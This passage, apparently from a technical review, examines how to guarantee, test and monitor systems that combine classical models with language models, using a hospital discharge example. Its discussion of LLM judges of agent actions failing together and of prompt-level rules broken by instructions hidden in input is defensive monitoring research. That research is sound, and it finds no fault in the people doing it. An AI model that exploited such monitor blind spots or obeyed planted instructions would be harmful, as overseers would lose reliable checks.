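The most encouraging evidence comes from Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. They compared language models with RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on human labels for each task. For each pair of models, they took the texts that at least one got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. On two tasks, this share averaged 52% and 63% for pairs of language models, and 24% and 27% when a language model was paired with RoBERTa. With independent errors, it would have been about 13% and 12%. On one of these tasks, judging whether tweets were civil, all five language model setups got the same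 298 tweets wrong, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right. A simple majority vote would still have got all 182 wrong, because the five language model setups would have outvoted RoBERTa.

Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) found a similar overlap in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*. They had another small classifier, mDeBERTa, and three language models label 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative. About 24% of mDeBERTa's errors were also errors for a given language model. They describe this overlap as low, but the language models made so few errors that the figure would have been about 4% if the errors were independent. More than half of GPT-5.4's errors were also errors for mDeBERTa.

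Errors overlapped most in a medical study, *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026). XGBoost and a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, predicted acute kidney injury for 300 hospital admissions from the same kind of tabular data. The language model saw four labelled examples but not XGBoost's predictions. It was wrong in 83% of the cases that XGBoost got wrong and in 21% of those that XGBoost got right.

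The language model was right in only nine of the cases where XGBoost was wrong, although the study calls the two models' failures complementary. A redundant design, which fails only when both models are wrong, would have failed in 14.7% of cases, not much better than XGBoost's 17.7%. A series design, which fails when either model is wrong, would have failed in 34.7% of cases. Because the models' errors overlapped, this is lower than the 43.7% expected if they were independent.

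Here are the joint error rates from four of these studies:

| Pair | Separate error rates | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (*FinGREAT*) | 7.2% and 7.2% | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| Two language model judges of agent actions (Yang) | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Hand-written rules and one of those judges (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
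| mDeBERTa and GPT-5.4 (Rajiv and colleagues) | 9.7% and 4.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost and Qwen 2.5 7B (Dasula and colleagues) | 17.7% and 31.7% | 5.6% | 14.7% |

Only the pair that included hand-written rules, which aren't a learned model, had nearly independent errors. The two checks in that pair failed together on just seven of 560 dangerous actions, so Yang concludes only that the study detected no link between their errors. On another team's collection, where every check missed most cases, the rules and the judges missed the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent.

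Yang also found that a component's test score can improve without improving the system. Additional rules cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But when the list was combined with any three of the four main judges, the system caught no more dangerous actions, because the judges already caught the ones that the new rules caught.

These studies ran the models separately, and connecting them can increase the overlap in their errors. A language model that is given a classifier's label often repeats the classifier's mistakes, and a model trained on another model's labels can learn to reproduce that model's errors. If the hospital wants its second language model to catch the ensemble's mistakes, it needs to measure how often the model catches them with the score already in the prompt.

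## Which methods can give a guarantee for the whole system?

Measured error rates describe the cases in a test. A guarantee also has to cover cases nobody has seen yet, so it needs either an assumption about where those cases will come from or a proof that holds for every possible case. Conformal prediction relies on such an assumption. Contracts between components rely on proof where possible and on testing elsewhere.

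### Conformal prediction for one component

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability the user chooses in advance. Its simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on.

Suppose the hospital's extractor gives probabilities for three values of the field "no help at home": yes, no and not documented. A nurse finds the correct value for nine past notes. For each note, the hospital takes the probability that the extractor gave to the correct value and subtracts it from 1. The result is a *nonconformity score*, which is high when the extractor considered the correct value unlikely. Here are the nine scores in order:

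0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.40, 0.70

For a 90% guarantee, the hospital uses the highest score, 0.70, as its threshold. For each new note, it keeps every value with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the extractor assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "yes", 0.35 to "not documented" and 0.05 to "no", the hospital keeps the first two values. If the extractor assigns 0.96 to "yes", the hospital keeps only "yes".

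The 90% comes from ranking the new note's score for its correct value alongside the nine other scores. If all ten notes come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it is the highest only one time in ten. The other nine times, it is at most 0.70 and the set contains the correct value. This argument works even if the extractor is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a poor extractor usually produces larger sets.

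In general, with n labelled cases and an acceptable miss rate of α:

threshold = the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

P(the set contains the correct value) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores are tied, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 labelled cases, a 90% guarantee therefore gives average *coverage* (the share of sets that contain the correct value) of between 90% and 90.1%. Very small samples limit the choice of α. For example, a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 notes.

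These guarantees require *exchangeability*, which means that every possible order of the labelled cases and the new case must be equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population meet this condition, but it fails if the labelled cases are notes written on last year's template and the new case is a note written on this year's.

The guarantee is also only an average across patients. The hospital could reach 90% coverage overall with 95% for 900 patients and 45% for the 100 who need an interpreter. The guarantee averages over calibration samples too, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that is too low. *TRAQ* (2023) describes a stricter version, in which coverage holds with high confidence for the calibration sample actually used.

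### Adding up the guarantees of finished components

In a series design, where every component's set must contain the correct answer, three components with 90% guarantees might all succeed only 70% of the time. The simplest fix is to divide the allowed miss rate equally among the components, so a 10% total gives two components 5% each, or three components 3.3% each. The total miss rate then stays within 10% however the misses overlap, but each component needs larger sets.

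Sets are also awkward to pass to the next component. If the extractor returns both "yes" and "not documented", the hospital has to run the ensemble once for each value. Ten fields with two possible values each would require 1,024 runs.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies components that their suppliers have already trained and calibrated separately. The test system had two stages. The first sorted network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or an attack that floods a server. The second identified which of four variants the attack was. Both stages were small open language models that Li fine-tuned to choose from these lists. The system therefore had no classical component, but the mathematics applies to any component that comes with a guarantee.

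Equal division met the 90% target on average, with coverage of 92.7% over six models and two datasets. One of the 12 combinations fell slightly short, at 89.4%, which does not violate a guarantee that holds on average. When a stage's set missed the correct label, the set was almost always empty because no label had reached the required probability. An operator could therefore see the problem and pass the case to an analyst.

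An audit can sometimes prove that the system fails less often than equal division allows. In a two-stage system, the auditor runs both stages on the same labelled cases and measures how often both miss. The system's exact failure rate is the sum of the two miss rates minus this overlap.

With three or more stages, the overlaps between pairs no longer determine the answer. In Li's example, each of three stages fails on 50 of 100 cases, and each pair fails together on 27. Two very different systems fit these numbers:

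| Of 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No stage fails | 27 | 4 |
| Exactly one fails | 0 | 69 |
| Exactly two fail | 69 | 0 |
| All three fail | 4 | 27 |
| The system fails | 73 | 96 |

A valid upper limit subtracts only two of the three overlaps from the sum, which gives 150 − 54 = 96. Subtracting all three gives 150 − 81 = 69, which is too low for both systems. For longer chains, the auditor can subtract the overlaps for any set of pairs that links all the stages without forming a loop.

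Finding overlaps takes a lot of labelled data. To prove any benefit, the audit has to include at least one case where both stages miss. If this happens in one case in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it, and Li proves that no valid method can work with far fewer. Proving that the system beats its target is a separate problem, and the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of cases.

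Li's main audits used 3,500 cases from one dataset and 1,376 from the other. With a target of 10%, they gave these average results:

| Evidence | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Equal division, with no audit | 10.0% |
| Separate audit of each stage | 10.6% |
| Separate audits and the overlap | 9.9% |
| Direct count of cases where either stage missed | 8.6% |
| Failure rate actually measured | 7.3% |

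The direct count gives a limit 13.7% below that of equal division, but it requires joint access to both stages. Combining separate audits with the overlap gains only 0.6%. Even this method needs pass-or-fail records matched case by case. An auditor with nothing but separate test results would have ended up with a worse limit than equal division gives for free. Audit size also matters: with 397 and 109 cases, even the direct count gave a limit of 12.4%. (The limits aren't quite the same kind of statement. The first holds on average over calibration samples, while the audited ones hold with 95% confidence for the particular systems that Li calibrated.)

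In an earlier version of the study, the estimated benefit was 37%. The second stage's correct label in that version was the first stage's label under another name, so a miss at one stage was nearly always a miss at the other. When Li gave the second stage a real task, the average correlation between misses fell from 0.78 to 0.30, and the estimated benefit fell to 14%. An auditor who defines the stages' failures badly can therefore measure an overlap that comes from the definitions rather than the models.

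Li also tested what happens when exchangeability fails, by calibrating a first stage on one dataset and applying it to traffic from the other. In all 12 tests, none of the 2,000 sets contained the correct label, although two of the models still ranked the correct label first in about 78% of cases. The models had given their answers probabilities close to 100% on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a very high threshold for including a label. Qwen3 32B, for instance, had to give a label a probability of at least 98.8%, but on the unfamiliar traffic it never gave the correct label more than 86.6%. The failure was at least easy to notice, because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty.

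### Calibrating the components together

If the hospital can see every component's scores for the same patients, it doesn't have to divide the error budget. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, proposes a single threshold for the whole pipeline:

1. Run the pipeline on labelled cases and record each component's nonconformity score.
2. For each case, keep only the highest of these scores.
3. Choose a threshold from the highest scores, exactly as for one component.
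4. Apply that threshold to every component.

The proof uses only the highest score in each case, because every component succeeds exactly when that score is within the threshold. For example, if a patient's scores are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.25, all three are within the threshold exactly when 0.40 is. With one score per case, the earlier argument about places in an order applies. Nobody has to estimate how the misses overlap, because the highest scores already reflect the overlap.

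Kotte tested the method on news text. A small classifier found names, a model that generates titles linked each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and another small model assigned a type, such as person or organisation. This is closer to a mixed system than Li's, although the models are old. The table compares PASC with equal division and with separate calibration, in which each component gets the full error budget:

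| Target | Separate calibration | Equal division | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Separate calibration misses every target, as expected. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, PASC's coverage should be at most about 90.1% under its theorem, but it was 96.4%. This limit applies only when no scores are tied, so many cases probably had the same highest score. Such ties would also explain why relaxing the target from 95% to 90% changed nothing.

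At the 80% target, PASC falls more than three percentage points short of its guarantee. Kotte attributes this to the single-threshold design, but the theorem should hold at any target if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, and here they may not have been. With a 95% target, the first component's coverage was 90.6% on the original test set. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test cases and split them again at random, coverage averaged 95.0%.

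A larger problem is that Kotte calculated the scores from each model's preferred answer instead of the correct one. The 96.4% coverage is therefore the share of cases in which all three components were confident enough, whether or not they were right. Coverage rose to 100% on Twitter posts and Wikipedia text, probably more because the threshold was permissive than because the models answered perfectly on unfamiliar text. The theorem would also apply to scores for the correct answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

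Li recommends joint calibration wherever possible. This is often impossible, because suppliers may reveal only their final answers, and scores from different kinds of model may not be comparable. In the hospital, a tree ensemble's 0.40 and a language model's 0.40 could mean quite different things. The theorem would still hold, but whichever component tends to have higher scores would determine the threshold, and the other components' sets could become uselessly large.

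### Dividing the risk in a cascade

In a cascade, only one stage answers each question, so the system's error rate is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions. If a stage answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, it contributes 2 percentage points to the system's error rate, although its own error rate is 20%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a guarantee on this sum.

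Each stage receives part of the total error budget. To certify a stage, Sun and colleagues run the whole cascade on n new labelled questions and count m, the number that this stage answers wrongly. The stage passes if:

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the stage's budget

Adding 1 to both the number of errors and the number of questions counts the next question as an error. In a test with multiple-choice exam questions, the first stage answered 81 of 318 questions wrong, so its adjusted error rate was 82 ÷ 319 = 25.7%, just within its budget of 26.3%. If every stage passes this check, the system's expected error stays within the total budget, provided that future questions are exchangeable with the test questions.

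These stage-by-stage checks do not test each component in isolation, because the earlier stages determine which questions reach the later ones. They can also be stricter than necessary. On mathematical word problems, the three stages' figures added up to 18.2%, within the total budget of 25%, but the cascade still failed because the third stage reached 3.12%, above its 3.07% share.

The main results use a total budget of 45%, which is very loose. Measured error rates were between 17% and 35% on three sets of questions, and the smallest budgets that passed were between 30% and 40%. The cascade also wasn't worth using, because its middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper on all three sets. On the word problems, that model got 86.7% right, compared with 75.3% for the cascade.

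The definition of failure also leaves out some wrong answers. When no stage is confident enough, the system returns its most confident answer, which never counts as an error. In the experiments, this happened on only 1% of the word problems and none of the other questions. But a cascade with very strict thresholds could answer most questions this way, get many of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

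All three stages were language models, but the proof does not require this. It would also apply to Sada and colleagues' cascade, in which a Naive Bayes classifier answers first.

### Contracts between components

A *contract* consists of an assumption about what a component receives and a guarantee about what it then does. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, use a standard rule for combining them:

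If component M₁ guarantees property P whenever assumption A holds, and component M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

Suppose the hospital wants to guarantee that the advice mentions a lack of help whenever the note plainly says that the patient has none and the patient has been admitted at least twice in the past year. It could write three contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
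|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The note plainly says that the patient has no help | The field is 1 | Tests: holds for at least 95% of patients |
| Tree ensemble | The field is 1 and the database shows at least two admissions | The score is at least 0.30 | Proof for every possible input |
| Advice model | The field is 1 and the score is at least 0.30 | The advice mentions the lack of help | Tests: holds for at least 98% of patients |

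Each component's guarantee is what the next component assumes. If the ensemble's contract is true, proving it is realistic because the trees follow fixed rules that a program can check. The other two contracts may fail for 5% and 2% of patients, so the guarantee for the whole chain holds for at least 93%. If the hospital instead used ordinary code to add a standard sentence whenever the field is 1 and the score is at least 0.30, the last contract would always hold and the figure would rise to 95%.

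A contract gives no guarantee when its assumption is false. If the only sign in the note that the patient lacks help is that her daughter has moved abroad, the system can omit the lack of help without breaking any contract. The hospital therefore needs to know both how often the contracts hold and how many patients fall outside their assumptions.

Păsăreanu and colleagues describe a car that must stop within three seconds of seeing a red light. It is easy to write a contract requiring the brakes to stop the car in time if the image classifier reports red. Writing one for the classifier is much harder, because nobody can define mathematically which images show a red light. The researchers instead group training inputs that are close together and share a label. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of the group's centre.

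The car is only an illustration. The method was applied to networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. These networks take five numbers as input instead of an image, and 177 regions of inputs were proved safe. In 125 of these regions the network always gives the expected advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong answer. There is no guarantee outside the regions, so the system needs a monitor that detects inputs that fall there and takes a safe action. Even inside the regions, the proof shows only that the network is consistent. We still have to assume that one label is right for the whole region.

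*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) combines proofs, tests and stated assumptions in one calculation. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if the components' failures are not independent. The pieces of evidence must be independent of each other, because their confidence levels are multiplied. Two results at 99.9% confidence therefore give a combined result at about 99.8%.

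Their main example is a braking system with three distance sensors: a radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning. The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, as they do in 35% of the simulated situations, they can prove that the measured distance is accurate. They then spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

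After eight hours of simulation, the contract-based method guaranteed that the car keeps a safe distance in at least 94.59% of situations, compared with 91.55% for testing the system as a whole. It passed that 91.55% after only 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. Writing the proofs for the car by hand took a long time, but an AI coding assistant wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. A proof checker verifies the proofs either way, so contracts may now take much less work to use.

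These gains depend on the sensor guarantees being true, and the results apply only to the simulations. The "learned" camera was simulated as the true distance plus random noise, so the study didn't test a real learned component. The hospital could still use the design by getting the number of past admissions from its database, its billing records and the language model, and taking the median. If the first two are accurate, a wrong number from the language model can't make the median wrong.

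### Can a contract cover free text?

A contract can cover the form of a text and the actions that follow from it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes contracts by how strongly a program enforces them. The weakest kind exists only as an instruction in the prompt, so it fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in its input. A stronger kind uses ordinary code to check the output, so it fails only when the check has a bug. The strongest kind removes the model's ability to break the rule. For example, the hospital's advice model can't order medication if it has no access to the ordering system.

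*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the assume-guarantee approach to a language model's tool calls. In its example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and guarantees that the model issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Code can check this because a refund has an amount, but it can't check in the same way whether advice to a nurse is sensible. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) treats a language model as satisfying such contracts only with some probability, and its layer automatically tries to repair outputs that break them.

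Conformal prediction is also hard to apply to free text. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) gives two reasons: nobody can score every possible text, and the resulting sets are too large to use. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues avoid scoring every text by sampling answers from the model one at a time. They calibrate a rule for when to stop, so that the collected answers include at least one acceptable one with the chosen probability, and use a second rule to remove poor candidates.

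In the hospital, a nurse would receive several drafts and have to find the good one. During calibration, somebody would also have to judge which drafts were acceptable, and the guarantee would depend on that person's standards. A simpler solution is to avoid free text where the decision matters. Ordinary conformal prediction could handle the list of 12 nursing actions in Kim, Lim and colleagues' system.

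### Updates and attackers

The methods differ in how much data they need from the assembled system and in how much of the work the hospital has to repeat after an update:

| Method | Data from the assembled system | After one component changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | Real inputs and correct answers for each component, not necessarily for the same cases | Recalibrate that component and those downstream of it |
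| Audit of finished components | Pass-or-fail results for every component on the same cases | Repeat the audit |
| One threshold (PASC) | Scores and correct answers for every component on the same cases | Recalibrate the whole pipeline |
| Cascade budgets | A new labelled sample for each stage, run through the whole cascade | Repeat the certification |
| Contracts | None for proofs, real inputs for tests | New evidence for that component, and new tests downstream of it |

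Contracts have the clearest advantage here because, as Vin and colleagues point out, only the components that have changed need new evidence. This is true of proofs that hold for every input, but it is less safe to assume for tests. An updated extractor can change what the advice model receives, and the 98% applies only to the inputs used in the test.

A proved contract can also still hold after an update that harms the system. The contract "the score is at least 0.30" would still hold after the extractor upgrade that left the ensemble understating flagged patients' risk. A contract requiring the score to match the true risk would have exposed the problem, but it would need an assumption about how often the flags are correct, and the upgrade changed that rate. Changes to earlier processing steps also count as updates, as with the deduplication that voided a privacy guarantee.

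Attackers are harder to handle than updates because they choose their inputs after studying the system, so those inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. A guarantee that the extractor is right for 95% of ordinary notes does not protect against someone who has found a wording that always misleads it. Recalibrating on past attacks helps only until the attacker finds a new wording. Kotte reports that every method tested eventually lost its coverage when the first component's output was deliberately corrupted.

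A proof for every possible input holds even against an attacker, but only for the component it covers. The ensemble will give the guaranteed score whenever the field is 1 and the database shows two admissions, even if the 1 came from a sentence an attacker planted. To protect the final advice, the hospital would also have to prove that the extractor can't be misled, and none of these methods can do that for free text.

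## How can the assembled system be tested and monitored?

Guarantees cover only some parts of a mixed system, so builders have to get most of their evidence about the whole system from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Records of past failures can help them decide what to look for.

### What goes wrong in use

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies, then sorted all 150 into 23 failure modes. The largest group, with 38 incidents, began in retrieval, the step that finds documents for a language model to use.

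In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its automatic checks while its output was wrong. People took 4.2 days on average to notice these *silent failures*, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, the retriever matched questions to documents by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but questions still went through the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned its usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days, until a user complained. Such errors are also hard to trace because their source may be several components upstream (Vinay, 2025, *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*).

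The real share of silent failures may be higher, because the study included only incidents that had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer. This excludes failures that nobody has noticed. The percentages are also rough. By the study's definitions, all of the 22% of incidents with well-formed but wrong outputs should also count as silent failures, yet the study found more than one of its recurring patterns in only 11% of incidents.

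To compare safeguards, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components, including a retriever, a language model and a set of tools. They used *fault injection*, deliberately breaking the system in 23 ways, one for each failure mode. They ran each fault 100 times with each safeguard and 100 times without it.

| Safeguard | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker: stops using a component after repeated failures and sends a fallback response | Failures reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds, but 30 seconds of fallback responses once triggered |
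| Quality gate: checks, for example, that retrieved documents are similar enough to the question | Caught 73% of silent failures | About 120 milliseconds |
| Isolation: gives each component its own memory and request limits | Failures affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% | 18% more peak memory |
| Semantic validator: checks whether an output makes sense | Caught 81% of well-formed but wrong outputs | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
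| Typed interface: checks the type of everything that passes between components | 92% fewer failures from mismatched data | 5 to 15 milliseconds per interface |

The quality gate required an average similarity of at least 0.62, so it would have caught the nine-day failure. But a gate that blocked every request would also catch every failure, so false alarms matter too, and Paul and Nandy don't report how often their checks raised them.

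With three or more safeguards, recovery took 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone. Basic monitoring alone is a weak baseline, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, because many teams already program their systems to retry failed requests. Real silent failures lasted days, much longer than either average, so the experiment probably didn't reproduce what makes them hard to notice. All the results come from a single test system whose classical components mainly served its search function, so they may not carry over to a system with a risk model in the middle.

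### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital could combine six kinds of test:

| Test | What it detects | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run past patients through the whole system | Wrong scores and bad advice, whatever the cause | Nurses' time to judge the advice | Which component is at fault |
| Test the ensemble on real extracted fields | Scores that don't match the patients' risk | Storage for the fields | Faults in the advice |
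| Replace one output with the correct one | Where the system loses quality | Correcting outputs by hand | Problems that need two repairs at once |
| Inject faults | Alarms that don't work | A separate copy of the system | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Break results down by group | Errors that affect some patients more | Extra cases from small groups | Groups that the records don't identify |
| Rerun everything after a change | Harm from new models and prompts | Repeating the other tests | Changes that a supplier doesn't announce |

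For the first test, the hospital needs patients whose outcomes it knows and whose records it didn't use to train the ensemble. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give a standard formula for the number of cases:

n = z² × m × (1 − m) ÷ ε²

Here m is the expected rate, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often the system omits advice about the lack of help when a patient has no help and returns within 30 days. If the rate is about 10%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes 139 such patients. They make up 50 in every 1,000 discharged patients, so the hospital needs about 2,800 past discharges. Nurses would have to identify the patients without help by reading the notes of the 390 or so who returned. Measuring the rate to within 2 points would take more than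 17,000 discharges.

Old cases can't show whether better advice would have kept a patient out of hospital, because the patient received whatever care the hospital gave at the time. They also include few rare situations. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) instead tests a system against descriptions of what it should do in particular situations. The method generates a varied set of these descriptions and turns them into test cases automatically. For the hospital, one description might read: "If the note says that the daughter who cared for the patient has moved abroad, the advice should mention the lack of help."

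Systems that answer questions from text and tables failed twice as often on the method's tests as on test sets put together by people. Such tests are therefore good at finding faults, but they don't estimate how often patients would get bad advice, because they don't include situations in proportion to how often they occur in the hospital.

### Finding the component at fault

End-to-end tests measure what users experience but make failures hard to diagnose, while component tests locate faults but can miss problems between components. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) therefore recommends using both. Rudd and colleagues compare component tests to unit tests, which check individual parts of a program and help isolate the source of a failure.

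Testing the ensemble on real extracted fields is the easiest diagnosis, because the hospital already knows which patients returned. If the ensemble was trained on nurse-checked fields, the test would show it predicting 172 returns when 140 occurred. The hospital has to save the fields exactly as the extractor wrote them, before anyone corrects them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. In a planning task with toy blocks, 40 of GPT-4's 100 initial plans were valid, but 88 were valid after a checking program had sent the faulty ones back for revision. Saving only the final plans would have made GPT-4 look more than twice as reliable as it was.

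Nushi and colleagues replaced outputs in the captioning system with correct ones. The hospital can do this with the fields, but a risk score has no correct value for a single patient, since the records show only whether the patient came back. Putting 0 or 1 in the prompt would give the advice model information that no risk model could have. A fairer replacement would be the return rate among similar patients.

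Even if correcting the fields doesn't improve the advice, the extractor may still matter, because the existing ensemble would still score patients without help at 0.30. The hospital should therefore repeat the test with a retrained ensemble.

A simpler test is to remove a component and check whether the final result changes. If the advice stays the same without the score, the score may be useless, or it may be useful but not used by the advice model. Rudd and colleagues warn that this test is a poor measure of a component's own quality when the component's effects pass through other components.

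### Injected faults and small groups

The most useful faults to inject are ones that produce well-formed data with the wrong meaning. The hospital could try these on a copy of its system:

- Set "no help at home" to 0 for every patient.
- Fill the field for admissions in the past year with the number of all past admissions.
- Replace the extractor with a smaller model from the same supplier.
- Add a false sentence about home circumstances to some of the notes.

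For each fault, the hospital would record whether an alarm goes off and how many patients get different advice before it does.

Rudd and colleagues also suggest making small changes to the input text, such as adding random spaces, swapping characters or rewording it. If the result for a case is very sensitive to these changes, a component upstream may be weak. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so testers first need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Rudd and colleagues suggest running the same inputs about ten or more times. They add that tests run only in quiet evening hours may miss variation that appears when the system is busy.

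The hospital needs to test enough patients from each small group to get a useful estimate for that group. In the earlier example, the extractor found 90% of the patients who had no help among those who speak the staff's language, and 60% among those who need an interpreter. With 50 such patients in each group, the gap is clear. If the interpreter group had only ten, the margin of error around 60% would be about 30 points, wide enough to include 90%. The hospital can test a larger share of patients from small groups, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates overall rates. It should also expect some false findings if it compares many groups. At the usual 5% significance level, 20 comparisons produce one false finding on average when there are no real differences.

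### After every change

A change that helps one task can harm another. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on three kinds of task, with 30 cases each. Adding generic rules raised the number of data extraction cases that Qwen 2.5 7B passed from 4 to 22. The same kind of addition lowered the number from 26 to 9 when the task was to answer questions from supplied sources and cite them. The test sets were small and Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could have the same problem if its extractor and advice model shared instructions and someone edited them to improve the extracted fields.

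Murin's comparison of two model sizes showed that changing the model can matter just as much. The hospital should therefore rerun the whole system, from notes to advice, after any change to a model or prompt.

Commey suggests keeping a set of 50 to 200 cases for testing every change. Even 100 random cases have a 13% chance of missing a failure that affects one patient in 50. Commey estimates that detecting a 5-point drop in the pass rate takes 400 to 600 cases per version. That is about right for a system that normally passes 92% to 95% of cases, but detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take nearly 1,100 per version. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number considerably. If their results differ on one case in ten, about 310 cases are enough.

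Much of this is easy to automate, but someone has to judge the new advice. Commey suggests using a language model for the first screening, provided that people check a sample of its results. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its version number, so the hospital should also rerun the tests regularly.

### Monitoring what passes between components

A format check can confirm that "no help at home" is either 0 or 1. To check that an extracted value is correct, the hospital has to compare it with other information. For example, the number of past admissions extracted from the note should match the hospital's database. The extractor could also copy out the sentence behind each flag, so that a program can confirm that the sentence is in the note. A nurse would still have to check that the sentence supports the flag, but could do so quickly.

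Paul and Nandy recommend that systems which must respond quickly log failed checks without delaying the response, and that builders use blocking checks only for high-stakes outputs. The hospital can use blocking checks more often because a nurse doesn't need the advice within milliseconds.

Some faults become visible only across many patients. The original extractor flags 18% of patients, so if 250 go home in a week, it should flag about 45. An alarm for weekly counts below 33 or above 57 would go off by chance about twice a year. The upgrade that removed the false flags would cut the count to about 23 a week and almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first week.

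The alarm doesn't show whether the extractor or the patients have changed. To find out, the hospital can run the same few hundred old notes through the extractor every week. Since the notes stay the same, a clear change in the flags must come from the extractor.

The extractor can also get worse while the share of patients it flags stays the same. Suppose it starts flagging only 45 of the 100 patients who have no help, fewer than before, and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 others. It still flags 180 patients in 1,000, but only a quarter of the flags are right, compared with half before. The hospital could detect this by comparing individual flags on the old notes, or by having a nurse check a random sample of new ones.

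### When outcomes arrive late

The hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned. At 250 discharges a week, more than 1,000 patients will have gone home before it has complete results for the first. Until then, it has to rely on checks of the fields and the advice.

Even once the outcomes are known, the totals may not reveal a problem. After the extractor upgrade, the ensemble predicts 122 returns among 1,000 patients, and 140 occur. Chance often produces a difference of about 10, so a gap of 18 is suspicious but not conclusive. The problem is much clearer among the 90 flagged patients, where the ensemble predicts 27 returns and 45 occur. The hospital should therefore compare predicted and actual returns separately for each important field.

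The hospital's actions also affect the outcomes. If home visits work, patients with high scores will return less often than predicted, and an accurate ensemble will seem to overestimate their risk. A fairer comparison would use patients who missed a visit for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a shortage of staff.

### Adjusting reliance as evidence accumulates

Samani and Atkeson propose that a system should adjust how much it relies on a language model as evidence about the model's performance comes in. For instance, it could change the weight it gives the model's answers, query the model less often, or check more of its answers.

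Checking takes resources and is itself prone to error. GPT-4 also judged plans in the planning task, accepting 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejecting one of 55 valid ones. The 100 checks therefore stopped seven invalid plans and lost one valid plan. They are worthwhile only if avoiding seven failures matters more than the resources spent on checking and the lost plan.

Suppose every flag at the hospital leads to an hour-long home visit, and a nurse can check a flag against the note in five minutes. If half the flags are wrong, checking 100 of them takes about 8 hours and saves 50 hours of unnecessary visits. If a new extractor's flags are right 98% of the time, the same checking saves only 2 hours of visits, so the hospital should no longer check every flag.

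Checking shouldn't stop altogether, because then nobody would notice if the extractor got worse. Samani and Atkeson recommend continuing to check a random sample.

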